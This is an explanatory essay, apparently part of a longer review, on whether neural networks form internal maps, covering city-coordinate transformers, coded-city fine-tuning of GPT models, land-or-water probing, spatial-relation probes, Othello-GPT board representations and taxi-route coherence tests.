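Editing an activation shows whether a stored position affects what a model writes. A model with a map should also be able to answer questions nobody has asked before, such as whether two straight roads cross, and to add new places. Both abilities are hard to test on a large language model, because its training text may already contain the answers. Core Francisco Park, a researcher at Harvard, avoided that problem by training small networks on text he generated.

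### Seven questions about a hidden map

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park gave random codes to 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. He trained small transformers, with six layers and 128 numbers per activation, on lines such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", where 769 is the distance between the two cities on a flat map, in tenths of a degree. The training text never included latitudes or longitudes. For each of the seven kinds of question, the table shows how a network trained only on that kind arranged the cities in its activations.

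| Task | Question | Arrangement of the cities |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Threads |
| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | Arcs |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | A two-dimensional surface |
| Compass | In which of eight directions does one city lie from another? | Separate clusters |
| Inside | Does a city lie within the outline around several others? | A diffuse cloud |
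| Perimeter | How long is the route around several cities? | Often a two-dimensional surface |
| Crossing | Does the line between two cities cross the line between two others? | Not learned |

Each task had a million lines of training text. The cities form 12,875,275 pairs, so the distance lines covered at most 8 per cent of them. A network that gave accurate distances for new pairs must have stored something about each city and learned an operation that works on any two. Word counts can't explain the result either, because Park chose the cities in each line at random, so neighbouring cities appeared together no more often than distant ones. The networks could learn the layout only from the answers.

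Linear probes recovered the coordinates almost perfectly from every network that learned its task, but the arrangements of the cities differed greatly, as the table shows. Park comments that "linear probing only surfaces what we look for". A high R² means that some weighted sum of the activations gives latitude, but it reveals little about how the cities are arranged in the other directions.

He compared the networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which does not involve coordinates. For each network, he made a table *K* of the dot products between the activations of every pair of cities, after subtracting the average. Two networks have similar representations if their tables, *K* and *L*, have a similar pattern:

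$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and the denominator adjusts for the overall size of the tables. A score of 1 means the two arrangements are the same up to rotation and scale. Pairs of networks that each trained on a single task scored as low as 0.48, even leaving out the crossing task. When each network trained on two tasks, every pair scored above 0.84. Park then averaged the scores over pairs with no task in common. The average rose from one task to two and levelled off at around 0.85 in the last three layers, with little gain from a third task.

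Park takes this as partial evidence for an idea that Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that the more tasks a network must do, the fewer representations work for all of them, so networks trained on many tasks should come to resemble each other. This is relevant to language models because predicting text involves many tasks. But Park's networks all had the same design, and a score of 0.85 still allows for differences between them. CKA can also miss differences in directions along which activations vary less, because dot products depend mostly on the directions where they vary most.

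Crossing is the best evidence in the study that different tasks share stored positions. To answer such a question from coordinates, a network has to find which side of a line each city lies on. For cities *a*, *b* and *c*, the sign of

$$s(a,b,c) = (x_b - x_a)(y_c - y_a) - (y_b - y_a)(x_c - x_a)$$

shows whether *c* is to the left or right of the line from *a* to *b*. The line from *a* to *b* crosses the line from *c* to *d* if *c* and *d* are on opposite sides of the first line, and *a* and *b* are on opposite sides of the second. There are about 83 trillion such questions about the 5,075 cities, so memorising answers is hopeless. A network that trained on crossing alone never got beyond chance, but it learned the task when any of the others accompanied it. Park suggests that the easier task gives the network positions that it can then use for crossing. He did not test this by editing the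 positions, but it is hard to see how else learning distances would help with crossings.

Another network learned all seven tasks. Its largest principal components, which Park calculated without using the coordinates, showed a recognisable map of the world. A probe therefore cannot have produced this map, though one could have produced the plotted map of Llama-2's places.

### A hundred cities in the Atlantic

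The seven-task network has one set of positions for its original cities and several operations that work on all of them, which is what a sceptic might reasonably ask for. To test whether it could take in new cities, Park invented 100 of them, which he called Atlantis, scattered around a point in the Atlantic at 35° N, 35° W. He continued the network's training with 100,000 lines on one task, each mentioning at least one Atlantis city, along with some of the original text to keep it from forgetting. He then tested it on the new cities with all the tasks.

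To compare tasks, he measured how far training closed the gap between the new cities and the original ones. For tasks with numerical answers, the score is

$$\text{improvement} = \frac{\log(e_{\text{before}}/e_{\text{after}})}{\log(e_{\text{before}}/e_{\text{original}})}$$

where *e* is the network's error on Atlantis before and after the extra training, and on the original cities. If the error starts at 1,000 and is 10 for original cities, reducing it to 100 scores 0.5. A score of 1 means that the network handles the new cities as well as the old.

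The results depended heavily on which task introduced the new cities. When the network learned them through the angle task, its performance improved considerably on every task. When it learned them through the distance task, it could give distances to the new cities but could not use those cities in any other task.

Park had expected that teaching with two tasks would work at least as well as teaching with the better of them:

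$$\text{Imp}_i(D_j \cup D_k) = \max\big(\text{Imp}_i(D_j),\ \text{Imp}_i(D_k)\big)$$

Imp<sub>*i*</sub> is the improvement on task *i*, and *D<sub>j</sub>* and *D<sub>k</sub>* are the training lines for tasks *j* and *k*. He tried all 21 pairs of tasks. Every pair that fell clearly short of this standard included distance, so the distance lines had interfered with learning from the other task. He calls distance a "divergent" task because, among networks trained on a single task, the distance network resembled the others least.

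He also fitted a probe to 4,000 of the original cities and applied it to Atlantis. The probe placed the new cities reasonably well after the network trained on angles and compass directions, but failed completely after the network trained on distances and perimeters. Across all the pairs, errors were nearly ten times larger when distance was involved. The mid-ocean location did not cause the failure, because a network trained on Atlantis from the start placed it as accurately as anywhere else. A network with about four times as many parameters showed the same pattern, so limited capacity is an unlikely cause.

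Park's explanation is that training on distances stores the new cities in directions that the other tasks don't use. The network may use one shared set of positions when it answers, but training only reduces error on the current examples, which doesn't require adding the new cities to that set.

A shared map therefore describes fairly well how the seven-task network handles its original cities, but only sometimes how it handles new ones. Adding a place to a satellite navigation device makes it available to every function. Park's network did something similar when it learned new cities from angles, but when it learned them from distances, it behaved as if it had stored them separately.

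If a language model failed to learn a new place from a few distances, that would be only weak evidence that it lacks a map. Park's network failed even after a thousand or more examples per city, and it still had a map of the other 5,075 cities.

The study's evidence is limited. Only one task, distance, turned out to be divergent, so the evidence linking divergence to poor transfer comes mainly from that task, and Park describes the link as a correlation without a known mechanism. The Atlantis cities are also close together, with a standard deviation of three degrees, so knowing only that a city is in the mid-Atlantic would be enough to answer many questions, such as its compass direction from Madrid. Text about real places also mixes distances, directions and borders with other information, so a language model rarely learns about a town from only one type of fact.

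### A city known only by its relations

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) did a similar experiment on the large language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They fine-tuned the models, which means they trained the finished models further on new examples. The examples used codes such as "City 50337" in place of the names of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos). Each example gave the distance or compass direction between a coded city and another city, and none gave a coded city's real name.

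To make simple shortcuts difficult, the researchers compared each coded place with 500 cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the models could not identify it from a near neighbour. They also added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to each distance and rounded the result to the nearest hundred, to keep the models from matching it to distances they had memorised. They then asked questions unlike those in training, such as what country City 50337 is in or what people eat there. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

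GPT-3.5 named the city correctly 56 per cent of the time. Given five dishes, four of them from nearby countries, it assigned 57 per cent probability to the right one on average, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Its typical error was 283 kilometres for distances to cities that were not in its training examples. GPT-4 did better on all of these, with a distance error of about 180 kilometres. When GPT-3.5 was given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned on them, it did no better than its baseline, so it probably worked out the cities during fine-tuning rather than while answering.

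The models did more than retrieve a stored sentence. No sentence in training linked City 50337 to France or to beef bourguignon, so they had to combine the city's relations to hundreds of other cities with what they had already learned. Marcus wrote in 2023 that systems built on correlation do not give flexible models that can "reliably support inferences on novel questions". GPT-3.5 made such inferences, but its success rate of 56 per cent falls short of the reliability he described.

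The choice of cities affects the result, however. When the hidden city was Ankara, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, about 350 kilometres away, even when the data included distances to other Turkish cities. Five hundred distances with errors of up to 200 kilometres are enough to locate a city to within about ten kilometres, so a model that calculated the position properly would not confuse the two. Treutlein and colleagues attribute the mistake to a strong preference for famous cities, which is why they chose these five cities. GPT-3.5 could tell London from Paris, but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city.

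The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of every conversation, also described the codes as a company's names for real cities and told the model it had access to the real names. The model therefore only had to find a familiar city that fitted the evidence, rather than put a new point on a map. It may also have read many distances for a city as famous as Paris, and could have compared the examples with those.

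Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied what such training changes inside a model by repeating the task on Gemma 3 12B, an openly available Google model. When they trained small sets of extra weights in every layer, the model learned almost nothing it could use to answer other questions about the cities. It did noticeably better when they trained extra weights in only one layer, in the middle of the network.

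In an even simpler test, the researchers trained one vector and added it to the activation at every mention of the coded city. For Tokyo, adding it at layers 14 to 16 gave the model a modest ability to answer the other questions. Wang and colleagues suggest, in what they call a "fuzzy hypothesis", that the model already has a representation of the concept, which later layers use for many purposes, and that training finds a vector that moves the code's activation towards it. In a parallel task with arithmetic functions, the trained vectors pointed in quite different directions from the difference between the code's activation and the real function's. Repeating the training also produced vectors that pointed in quite different directions from one another. The vectors therefore do something more complicated than copy one stored location.

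If the hypothesis is right, the model treats City 50337 as another name for Tokyo and applies everything it associates with Tokyo, including its food. The result is still some evidence about location, because the model had to identify Tokyo from distances and directions. But it is weaker evidence that a language model can take in a new place than Atlantis is for Park's network, since Atlantis had no familiar counterpart. A closer equivalent to the Atlantis test would give a language model distances to an invented town at an arbitrary point, then ask for the nearest real town or the direction to a third place.

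### Land or water at any point

Another way to test for a map is to ask a model about positions that have no name. In *How Does a Blind Model See the Earth?* (2025), a LessWrong post, a user called henry did this with dozens of language models. For each point on a grid, henry gave the latitude and longitude and asked the model to reply with only "Land" or "Water". The relative probability of the two words set the shade of one pixel on a map. When a model's probabilities were not available, henry sampled four answers per point instead (Willison, 2025).

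Most of the maps have one pixel for every two degrees, so each took 16,200 questions. The model received each point in a separate conversation, so it could not use earlier answers to keep later ones consistent.

Larger models generally produced much better maps. Among Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, the smallest, with 500 million parameters, answered "Land" almost everywhere. At 7 billion parameters, rough shapes for the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania were distinct. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters drew the Americas well, and henry described the result for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as "extremely good". But a 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 model did worse than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Fine-tuning sometimes made the maps worse too. A version of Qwen specialised for coding, for example, produced a much poorer map than the general model.

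Readers objected that the coordinates of thousands of places appear in public databases and Wikipedia articles, so the models may have memorised them. henry replied that memorising towns would produce spikes of land around populated areas, whereas the smaller models' errors were smooth, rounded blobs. This suggests that the models had learned something that covers the spaces between known points.

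However, a smooth map does not show that the model connects coordinates to the positions of named places. Nearby points usually have similar numbers, so a model could learn that coordinates near 50° N, 10° E tend to be on land without relating them to Germany. One of the mid-sized Qwen maps has a cross along the points where latitude and longitude are the same number. No geographic feature follows those lines, so at least part of that model's answer depended on the digits.

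Another reader tried what3words, a system that gives every small square on the Earth three random words. Neighbouring squares have unrelated words, so a model can't use similar addresses as a guide. Even with web search, GPT-5 concluded that an address in Westminster, in central London, was probably at sea. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that the success with coordinates may depend a lot on nearby places having similar numbers.

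One reader suggested asking the same models to draw a map and checking whether it has the same errors as the map made from their answers about land and water. Shared errors would point to a single underlying store. A probe would allow the same comparison. One of the Qwen models apparently exaggerated the size of Australia in its answers, so a probe of that model might also place Australian towns too far apart.

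The post contains no scores, because henry preferred to show the maps rather than rank the models, so the improvement with size is a strong impression, not a measured result. Any scoring would need to account for water covering about 71 per cent of the Earth's surface, since a model that always answered "Water" would be right for most of it. A model may also know more than its bad answers suggest. As a reader pointed out, a person may be able to draw a good map from memory but not be able to say what lies at a given latitude and longitude.

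### Objects in a sentence

The experiments so far concern places that the model learned about in training. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Matthieu Tehenan and colleagues studied positions that a model had just read about. They gave a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 sentences such as "The cup is above the table", made from 61 household objects and six relations, and recorded its activations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly at all three layers tested.

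That result is less impressive than it seems, because the sentence contains the relation. A probe at the end of "The cup is above the table" could succeed by detecting the word "above", even if the model doesn't represent the cup's position.

Tehenan and colleagues tested whether the model composes spatial relations. If it stores positions as on a map, the activation for "diagonally above and to the left" should resemble the sum of those for "above" and "left". They measured the resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For the four diagonal relations in a plane, it averaged 0.40 in the full activations and 0.99 after they reduced the activations to the two directions that best separated the relations.

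A similarity of 0.40 between vectors with thousands of numbers is far above chance, but the sum is still a poor match for the actual activation. The 0.99 figure shows a close match in the small part of the activation that distinguishes the relations. A close match is also easier to get in a plane, where two random arrows lie within 45 degrees of each other a quarter of the time. And since the description of a diagonal contains both words, the activation might resemble the sum because it contains traces of both.

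Opposite relations should also point in opposite directions. In the full activation at layer 24, "left" and "right" scored 0.96 on a scale where 1 means exact opposites. "Above" and "below" scored 0.45, and "in front" and "behind" only 0.11. The model therefore seems to represent depth much more weakly than left and right.

Steering also worked least well for depth, succeeding 62 per cent of the time for "in front" and almost never for "behind". Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it is spread over several tokens. But steering did far worse on "behind", which is a single word, and worked every time for "to the left of", which has at least as many words as "in front of". A weak representation of depth would explain these results better.

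The study defines a spatial world model as a set of objects with positions in three-dimensional space, but the relations it uses have no lengths, so a cup one metre above a table and a cup ten metres above it produce the same sentence. The best test for positions would be to ask how two objects are related when no sentence relates them directly, but the reported experiments don't include it. For example, if the cup is above the table and the book is to the left of the cup, the book must be above and to the left of the table. A model that had placed all three objects in one space could work this out immediately.

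### Pairs of places and pairs of dates

GPT-3.5 correctly answered every question about the compass direction between a coded place and a distant city, and Treutlein and colleagues considered this part of the task trivial. Yet when El-Shangiti and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B which of two places had the higher latitude, it was right only 56 per cent of the time, although it could state both latitudes. Besides being a different model, GPT-3.5 had been trained on thousands of direction questions, while the form of question was unfamiliar to Llama-3-8B. A model that does poorly on comparisons may therefore encode positions but not have learned to use them for that kind of question.

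The direction questions were also easier because all the cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from the coded place, so knowing a city's country was usually enough to give its direction. The distance error of 283 kilometres is no larger than a model might make by placing a city at the centre of a medium-sized country. Neither result therefore shows that the model combined the positions of cities rather than countries.

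The coded cities and Atlantis don't involve dates, and a similar experiment with dates would need a different design. A model has to combine several distances to find a position on a map, but "Person 50337 died 31 years before Dante" gives the date after one subtraction. The test would be harder if it gave only the order of deaths. If Person 50337 died after Blanche of Castile and before Dante, the date is between 1252 and 1321, and each further comparison can narrow the range. Comparisons with a hundred well-known people whose deaths are spread evenly over a thousand years would fix the date to within about ten years. A model that had placed the person on a timeline could then say which unmentioned rulers or writers were alive at the same time.

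Llama-3-8B did much better at ordering births and deaths than at comparing latitudes, perhaps because people write about who came before whom far more often than about which of two cities is further north. Language models also have to compare numbers for many other purposes, so success on dates is weaker evidence that the model has a specific timeline than success on distances would be that it has a map.

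### What has become of Marcus's predictions?

In October 2023, Marcus made several predictions about what language models could not do. The evidence above is most relevant to his general claim about novel questions. If the claim means that these systems cannot make new inferences at all, it is wrong, because GPT-3.5 could often name a hidden city from its distances to other cities and say what people eat there. It is more plausible if it means that they do so unreliably, given the confusion of Ankara with Istanbul.

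His more specific predictions need separate tests. He asks whether a traveller between two kingdoms on an invented continent must cross a third territory. The answer is yes if removing that territory from the map leaves no route between them. An invented map is a good choice because the model can't have memorised the answer. But the model has to both read borders from a picture and reason about routes, so a failure would not show which ability it lacked. Giving it a list of which territories border each other, instead of a picture, would test the reasoning alone.

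Park's crossing task required a similar kind of judgement, and his network made it without being given a picture. But the network had trained on a million examples about a single, fixed map, and Marcus wanted a system that could handle a map it had never seen. Wurgaft and colleagues came closer to what Marcus wanted with an experiment in which a model learned a five-by-five grid of words from its prompt, though the grid was far simpler than an imaginary continent.

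He expected ChatGPT to be unreliable at counting the white bishops in a chess game after 37 moves and at explaining what had happened to a captured pawn. Tehenan and colleagues cite several studies in which transformers trained on records of chess or Othello games developed internal representations of the board that can be decoded linearly. Such a network has at least the information needed to count the bishops. ChatGPT was trained on text of all kinds, so those results do not show that it would do the same.

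A fair test would use many games, because most positions after 37 moves have no more than two white bishops and a guess would often be right. The board at move 37 doesn't show when a pawn was taken, so to answer the pawn question a model would have to find the capture in the record of moves, which is still in the conversation.

A current system could also answer both questions by replaying the whole game in writing. If it does so reliably, Marcus's prediction about what such systems can do is wrong, but written working is weak evidence that a system keeps a board in its activations. Written reasoning also complicates tests of geography. A reader who applied the land-or-water experiment's method to the Mandelbrot set, a mathematical shape, used GPT-4o because OpenAI's interface gave no way to switch off reasoning in GPT-5.

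None of the experiments above tests Davis's bet about misplaced cities. Park's networks show that a transformer can calculate distances from stored positions when training strongly favors it, but they don't show whether Llama-2 does.

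## Can a state be decodable while the model as a whole is incoherent?

Nobody can write down everything a consistent model of Llama-2's world should predict, because that world includes anything people write about. But researchers can do this for a board game or a street network. Several groups have trained transformers on records of moves or turns and compared the transformers with the true rules. They found accurate probes both in transformers that followed the rules consistently and in ones that did not.

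### Reading an Othello board

Othello starts with four discs in the middle of an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move can therefore change squares far from the new disc.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, the eight-layer transformer that Mitchell discusses, on games of random legal moves. Each move was a token such as "E3", and the network received no board, colours or rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93 per cent before training.

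They then fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of the squares wrong at every layer, only slightly better than on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe got 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer, while the same kind of probe got about a quarter wrong on an untrained network. An untrained network's activations also carry some information about the moves, so the nonlinear probe's low error rate evidently depended on the training. This partly answers Mitchell's worry about flexible probes.

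Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the linear probes had failed because of the labels. The probes that succeeded, and that made Mitchell reconsider, classified each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player at that step. Let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *s* be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. Then the colour *c*, which is 1 for black and −1 for white, is a product:

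$$c = m \times s$$

A weighted sum cannot compute this product, because any weight on *m* that gives the right colour on Black's turns gives the wrong colour on White's. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong coordinates.

Both groups also edited the board state encoded in the network's activations. Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed one disc in each of 1,000 test positions and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit cut the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it cut the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding a vector at each layer.

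The Othello edits are much stronger evidence than any of the edits to cities or dates. Changing one disc in the model's representation of the board changed the whole set of moves it predicted as legal to fit the new board, even when that board could not have appeared in training. The equivalent for geography would be an edit to Lyon's position that changed its distances to every other city to match.

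### Many local rules

The evidence that Othello-GPT works out the board with narrow rules comes from students in a 2024 training programme that Nanda helped to run. In one rule, which Mitchell describes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, a neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player's colour.

The rule is a reasonable guess. If the move to A4 captured the discs on B4 and C4, D4 must already have held one of the mover's discs, so all three squares now belong to the mover. But the neuron responds to whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not who owned them, so it also fires when the move captured nothing in that row. Rules in later layers then have to correct the error.

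The design of a transformer explains some of the untidiness that troubles Mitchell. The obvious way to track the board is to start with the opening position and update it after each move, which takes up to 60 sequential steps. As Nanda and colleagues point out, a transformer cannot feed its results back into itself this way, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it has to make many checks at the same time. An ordinary program that loops over the board also performs a long series of local checks, and we call it an algorithm because a short rule generates them all. The rule for A4 applies only to that square, but a researcher could look for a similar short rule in Othello-GPT by testing whether its rules for different rows are shifted copies of one another.

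Mitchell's example of a ten-by-ten board is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network has no tokens for the extra squares and so could not play on the larger board even if it had learned the most general rule possible.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the original experiment to seven language models and reports that they learned similar features of the board. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to one network, but the models could all encode the board accurately and still compute it with local rules.

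Research on chess suggests that networks can go beyond local rules. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess engine Leela Chess Zero represents good future moves, and that its choice of move depends on these representations in some positions. However, Leela receives the board as input and plays to win, so the finding concerns planning from a known state, not reconstructing a state from a sequence of moves.

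### Two routes to the same corner

A network that predicts legal moves well may still have no model of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows. Players drop discs until the grid is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. A program that picks columns at random contains no information about the board, but it makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns rarely fill up until late in the game.

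Vafa and colleagues therefore test whole sequences. They trained transformers to predict the turns in taxi journeys on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One training set contained only shortest routes. For another, they randomly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic before finding the shortest routes. A third contained random walks.

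Their first test, compression, takes two routes, *s*₁ and *s*₂, that lead to the same intersection with the same destination. Let *L*(*s*) be the set of continuations in which the network gives every turn a probability above 1 per cent. The network passes if

$$L(s_1) \setminus L(s_2) = \varnothing$$

which means that it accepts every continuation of the first route after the second route too. The other test, distinction, takes routes that lead to different states, so that some continuations are possible after one and not the other. Recall is the share of these real differences that the network also makes, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are real.

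| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A linear probe correctly identified the taxi's location from the first network's activations 91 per cent of the time, but the network usually gave different continuations after two routes to the same place.

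The compression test is strict, however. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes and counted the pair as a failure if even one turn fell below the threshold. If a pair's continuations contained 750 turns and the network went wrong on one turn in a thousand, it would fail more than half the pairs. The sampled routes were also random walks, unlike the direct routes that the first two networks were trained on. Vafa and colleagues used only routes that the network considered plausible, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

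The detour test is easier to interpret. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the network's chosen turns with random legal ones and checked whether it still reached the destination. With a 1 per cent chance of replacement at each turn, the share of valid journeys from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99 per cent to 69 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance, it fell to 8 per cent. The training sequences averaged about 40 tokens, so only about a third of journeys would have included a detour at the 1 per cent rate, and one detour was apparently enough to make most of those journeys fail.

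The network trained on random walks did far better. It completed 97 per cent of journeys even when half its turns were replaced, although it had failed the compression test on half the pairs. A network can therefore be inconsistent by a strict standard and still complete nearly all its journeys after wrong turns.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each network's routes implied. They sampled 6,400 journeys and added a new street only when a route would otherwise have been impossible. The map for the random-walk network includes streets that the network labelled north-west but that run east, and streets that would have to pass over others on bridges. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they introduced errors into correct routes at the same rate and drew the map again. The new map was much closer to Manhattan. A false street on the map does not establish that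 the network has stored that street, however. It could also appear because the network lost track of the taxi's position and the drawing method added a street to account for the next turn.

### Random games and expert games

The same tests give opposite results for two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for recall. It also played almost perfectly when Vafa and colleagues replaced some of its moves. The students found a collection of local rules in this same network, so having many local rules evidently does not make a network incoherent.

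The other network had trained on about 110,000 championship games. It scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for distinction recall, and when Vafa and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of its moves at random, only 5 per cent of its games remained legal. Yet a nonlinear probe could read about 90 per cent of the squares correctly. The network's task may explain part of the failure. A champion's next move depends on strategy as well as on what is legal, and earlier moves hint at the players' styles, so treating two routes to the same board differently could help the network predict the next move. But this would hardly explain why it made illegal moves after some of its moves were replaced.

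In both domains, networks trained on random sequences learned more of the underlying structure than networks trained on purposeful ones. This is a problem for learning geography from text, which is purposeful. People write about the routes they take, the cities they visit and the borders that matter to them, and rarely about the distance between two arbitrary villages.

Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the full arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it judged further clues consistently in only 21 per cent of cases. Llama-2-70b, the largest model in the original study of places and dates, scored 77 per cent on the puzzles and 8 per cent on consistency. Both models date from 2023 and could write out their reasoning, so the figures measure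 the whole system's answers rather than any single internal state.

### Planets and random walks

Vafa and others later tested whether a network that predicts motion has learned the law behind it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) introduces the "inductive bias probe", which gives a trained network a small amount of information about a new problem and examines how it extrapolates. The network in question had trained on the orbits of planets. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, its predictions for the force on a planet should follow

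$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The network predicted the trajectories accurately, but when the researchers searched for a formula that matched its force predictions, they found a nonsensical one. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes this as a failure that persisted with as many as 20 billion training tokens and had no clear explanation.

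A network can predict the rest of an orbit from its shape without representing the force that keeps the planet in it. This counts against the inference, in the first version of Gurnee and Tegmark's abstract, that decodable coordinates show a model of the process that generated the data. It doesn't count against the weaker claim that a network has a map of cities, since cities do not move. The 2025 study also found that networks that did better on the inductive bias probe did better on related tasks after further training on them, so the probe has some practical value.

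The study of grid walkers, *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, addresses the opposite possibility, that a network represents more than its task requires. Take the version in which the walker must return home after 20 steps. Let *x* and *y* be its position relative to home, *u* = *x* + *y*, *v* = *x* − *y*, and τ the number of steps left. If the next step changes *u* by Δ*u* and *v* by Δ*v*, its probability is

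$$P = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 - \frac{u}{\tau}\,\Delta u\right)\left(1 - \frac{v}{\tau}\,\Delta v\right)$$

The next-step probabilities depend only on the ratios *u*/τ and *v*/τ. A walker five squares east of home with 15 steps left and one four squares east with 12 steps left both step west with probability 4/9, east with probability 1/9, and north or south with probability 2/9 each. A network could therefore predict the next step perfectly without distinguishing the two states.

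The transformers distinguished them anyway. Three numbers based on the walker's position and the step count accounted for 86 to 99 per cent of the variation in the activations after the first attention stage. This is because the attention head gives nearly equal weight to all the moves so far, and the average of the moves is the walker's position divided by the number of steps. The network therefore gets the position with almost no extra computation.

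Language models might similarly acquire some coordinates because the models' design makes those coordinates easy to compute, even where the next word does not depend on them. The recurrent networks in the same study showed that good prediction does not require such a layout. But the experiment did not test how either type of network performs under conditions that differ from training.

### What carries over to cities

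The state of an Othello board depends on every move so far, and there are far too many possible games to memorise, so a network that encodes the board for a new game must have computed it rather than looked it up. Vienna's position, however, is the same in every text, so a language model can store it once and retrieve it whenever the name appears. Decoding Vienna's latitude therefore does not rule out a simple lookup.

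The Othello evidence is stronger than the evidence from coordinates mainly because the Othello network computes a changing state. That difference is also a reason not to transfer the conclusion, since success at computing a changing state does not show that the same kind of network relates fixed positions to each other. Training also gives the Othello network more incentive to track the board, because every token in a game depends on it, whereas knowing a city's latitude helps with only a small fraction of the words in ordinary text.

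A closer counterpart to geography in Othello is the layout of the squares. B4 lies next to A4 in every game, but the network was not given this information and had to learn from the moves how 60 arbitrary tokens fit together. Li, Hopkins and colleagues found signs of a layout when they plotted the weights of their probes. Neighbouring squares formed a rough grid, clearer than the one from an untrained network. But the rule for A4, B4, C4 and D4 relates only those four squares, whereas a network that had placed all the squares in one shared space could in principle apply a single rule to any straight line. Othello-GPT's representation of the layout may therefore be closer to a list of local relations than its performance suggests.

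The results on taxi networks apply more directly to geography, and they are a reason for caution. The researchers could check the coherence of those networks because two routes can lead to the same corner. A language model can be checked in a similar way because two descriptions can pick out the same city, as "Vienna" and "the capital of Austria" do. If a model gives different distances to Prague for the two descriptions, it is not working from one consistent position, even if a probe decodes the latitude accurately from both.

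### People use rules of thumb too

Defenders of world models can reply that the tests set too high a standard. Someone who knows that Nevada is east of California will probably place Reno east of Los Angeles, although Reno is further west. We would not conclude that they have no mental map of the United States. Mitchell agrees that people probably solve problems with a mixture of abstract models and rules of thumb.

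Othello-GPT also appears to combine a world model with shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became decodable. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Yet editing the network's board representation at that stage still changed the predicted moves correctly, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network therefore used the board even though it had a shortcut available. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite Othello-GPT as a case in which an internal world model exists alongside brittle rules.

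The reply answers the claim that a few inconsistencies prove there is no world model. It is a weaker defence of the taxi network trained on shortest routes, because most of that network's journeys failed after a single unexpected turn. A driver with patchy knowledge of Manhattan would make mistakes in unfamiliar districts, but would usually find another way round a closed street.

Mitchell also suspects that people and networks differ in how much they rely on rules. She guesses that people's limited working memory, speed and energy force them to form abstract models, while a network with millions of parameters can store a vast number of specific rules. This is speculation, and the random-game version of Othello-GPT shows that a large collection of rules can behave very consistently. But her guess is a reason not to assume that a network's errors come from the same mixture of rules and abstract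 models as people's errors do.

For places, the pattern of errors could help to distinguish a patchy map from a reliance on rules. A language model with a patchy map would do badly on every kind of question about certain regions, because its positions there are wrong. A model that relied on rules would do well on familiar kinds of question about a region's towns and badly on unfamiliar kinds about the same towns.
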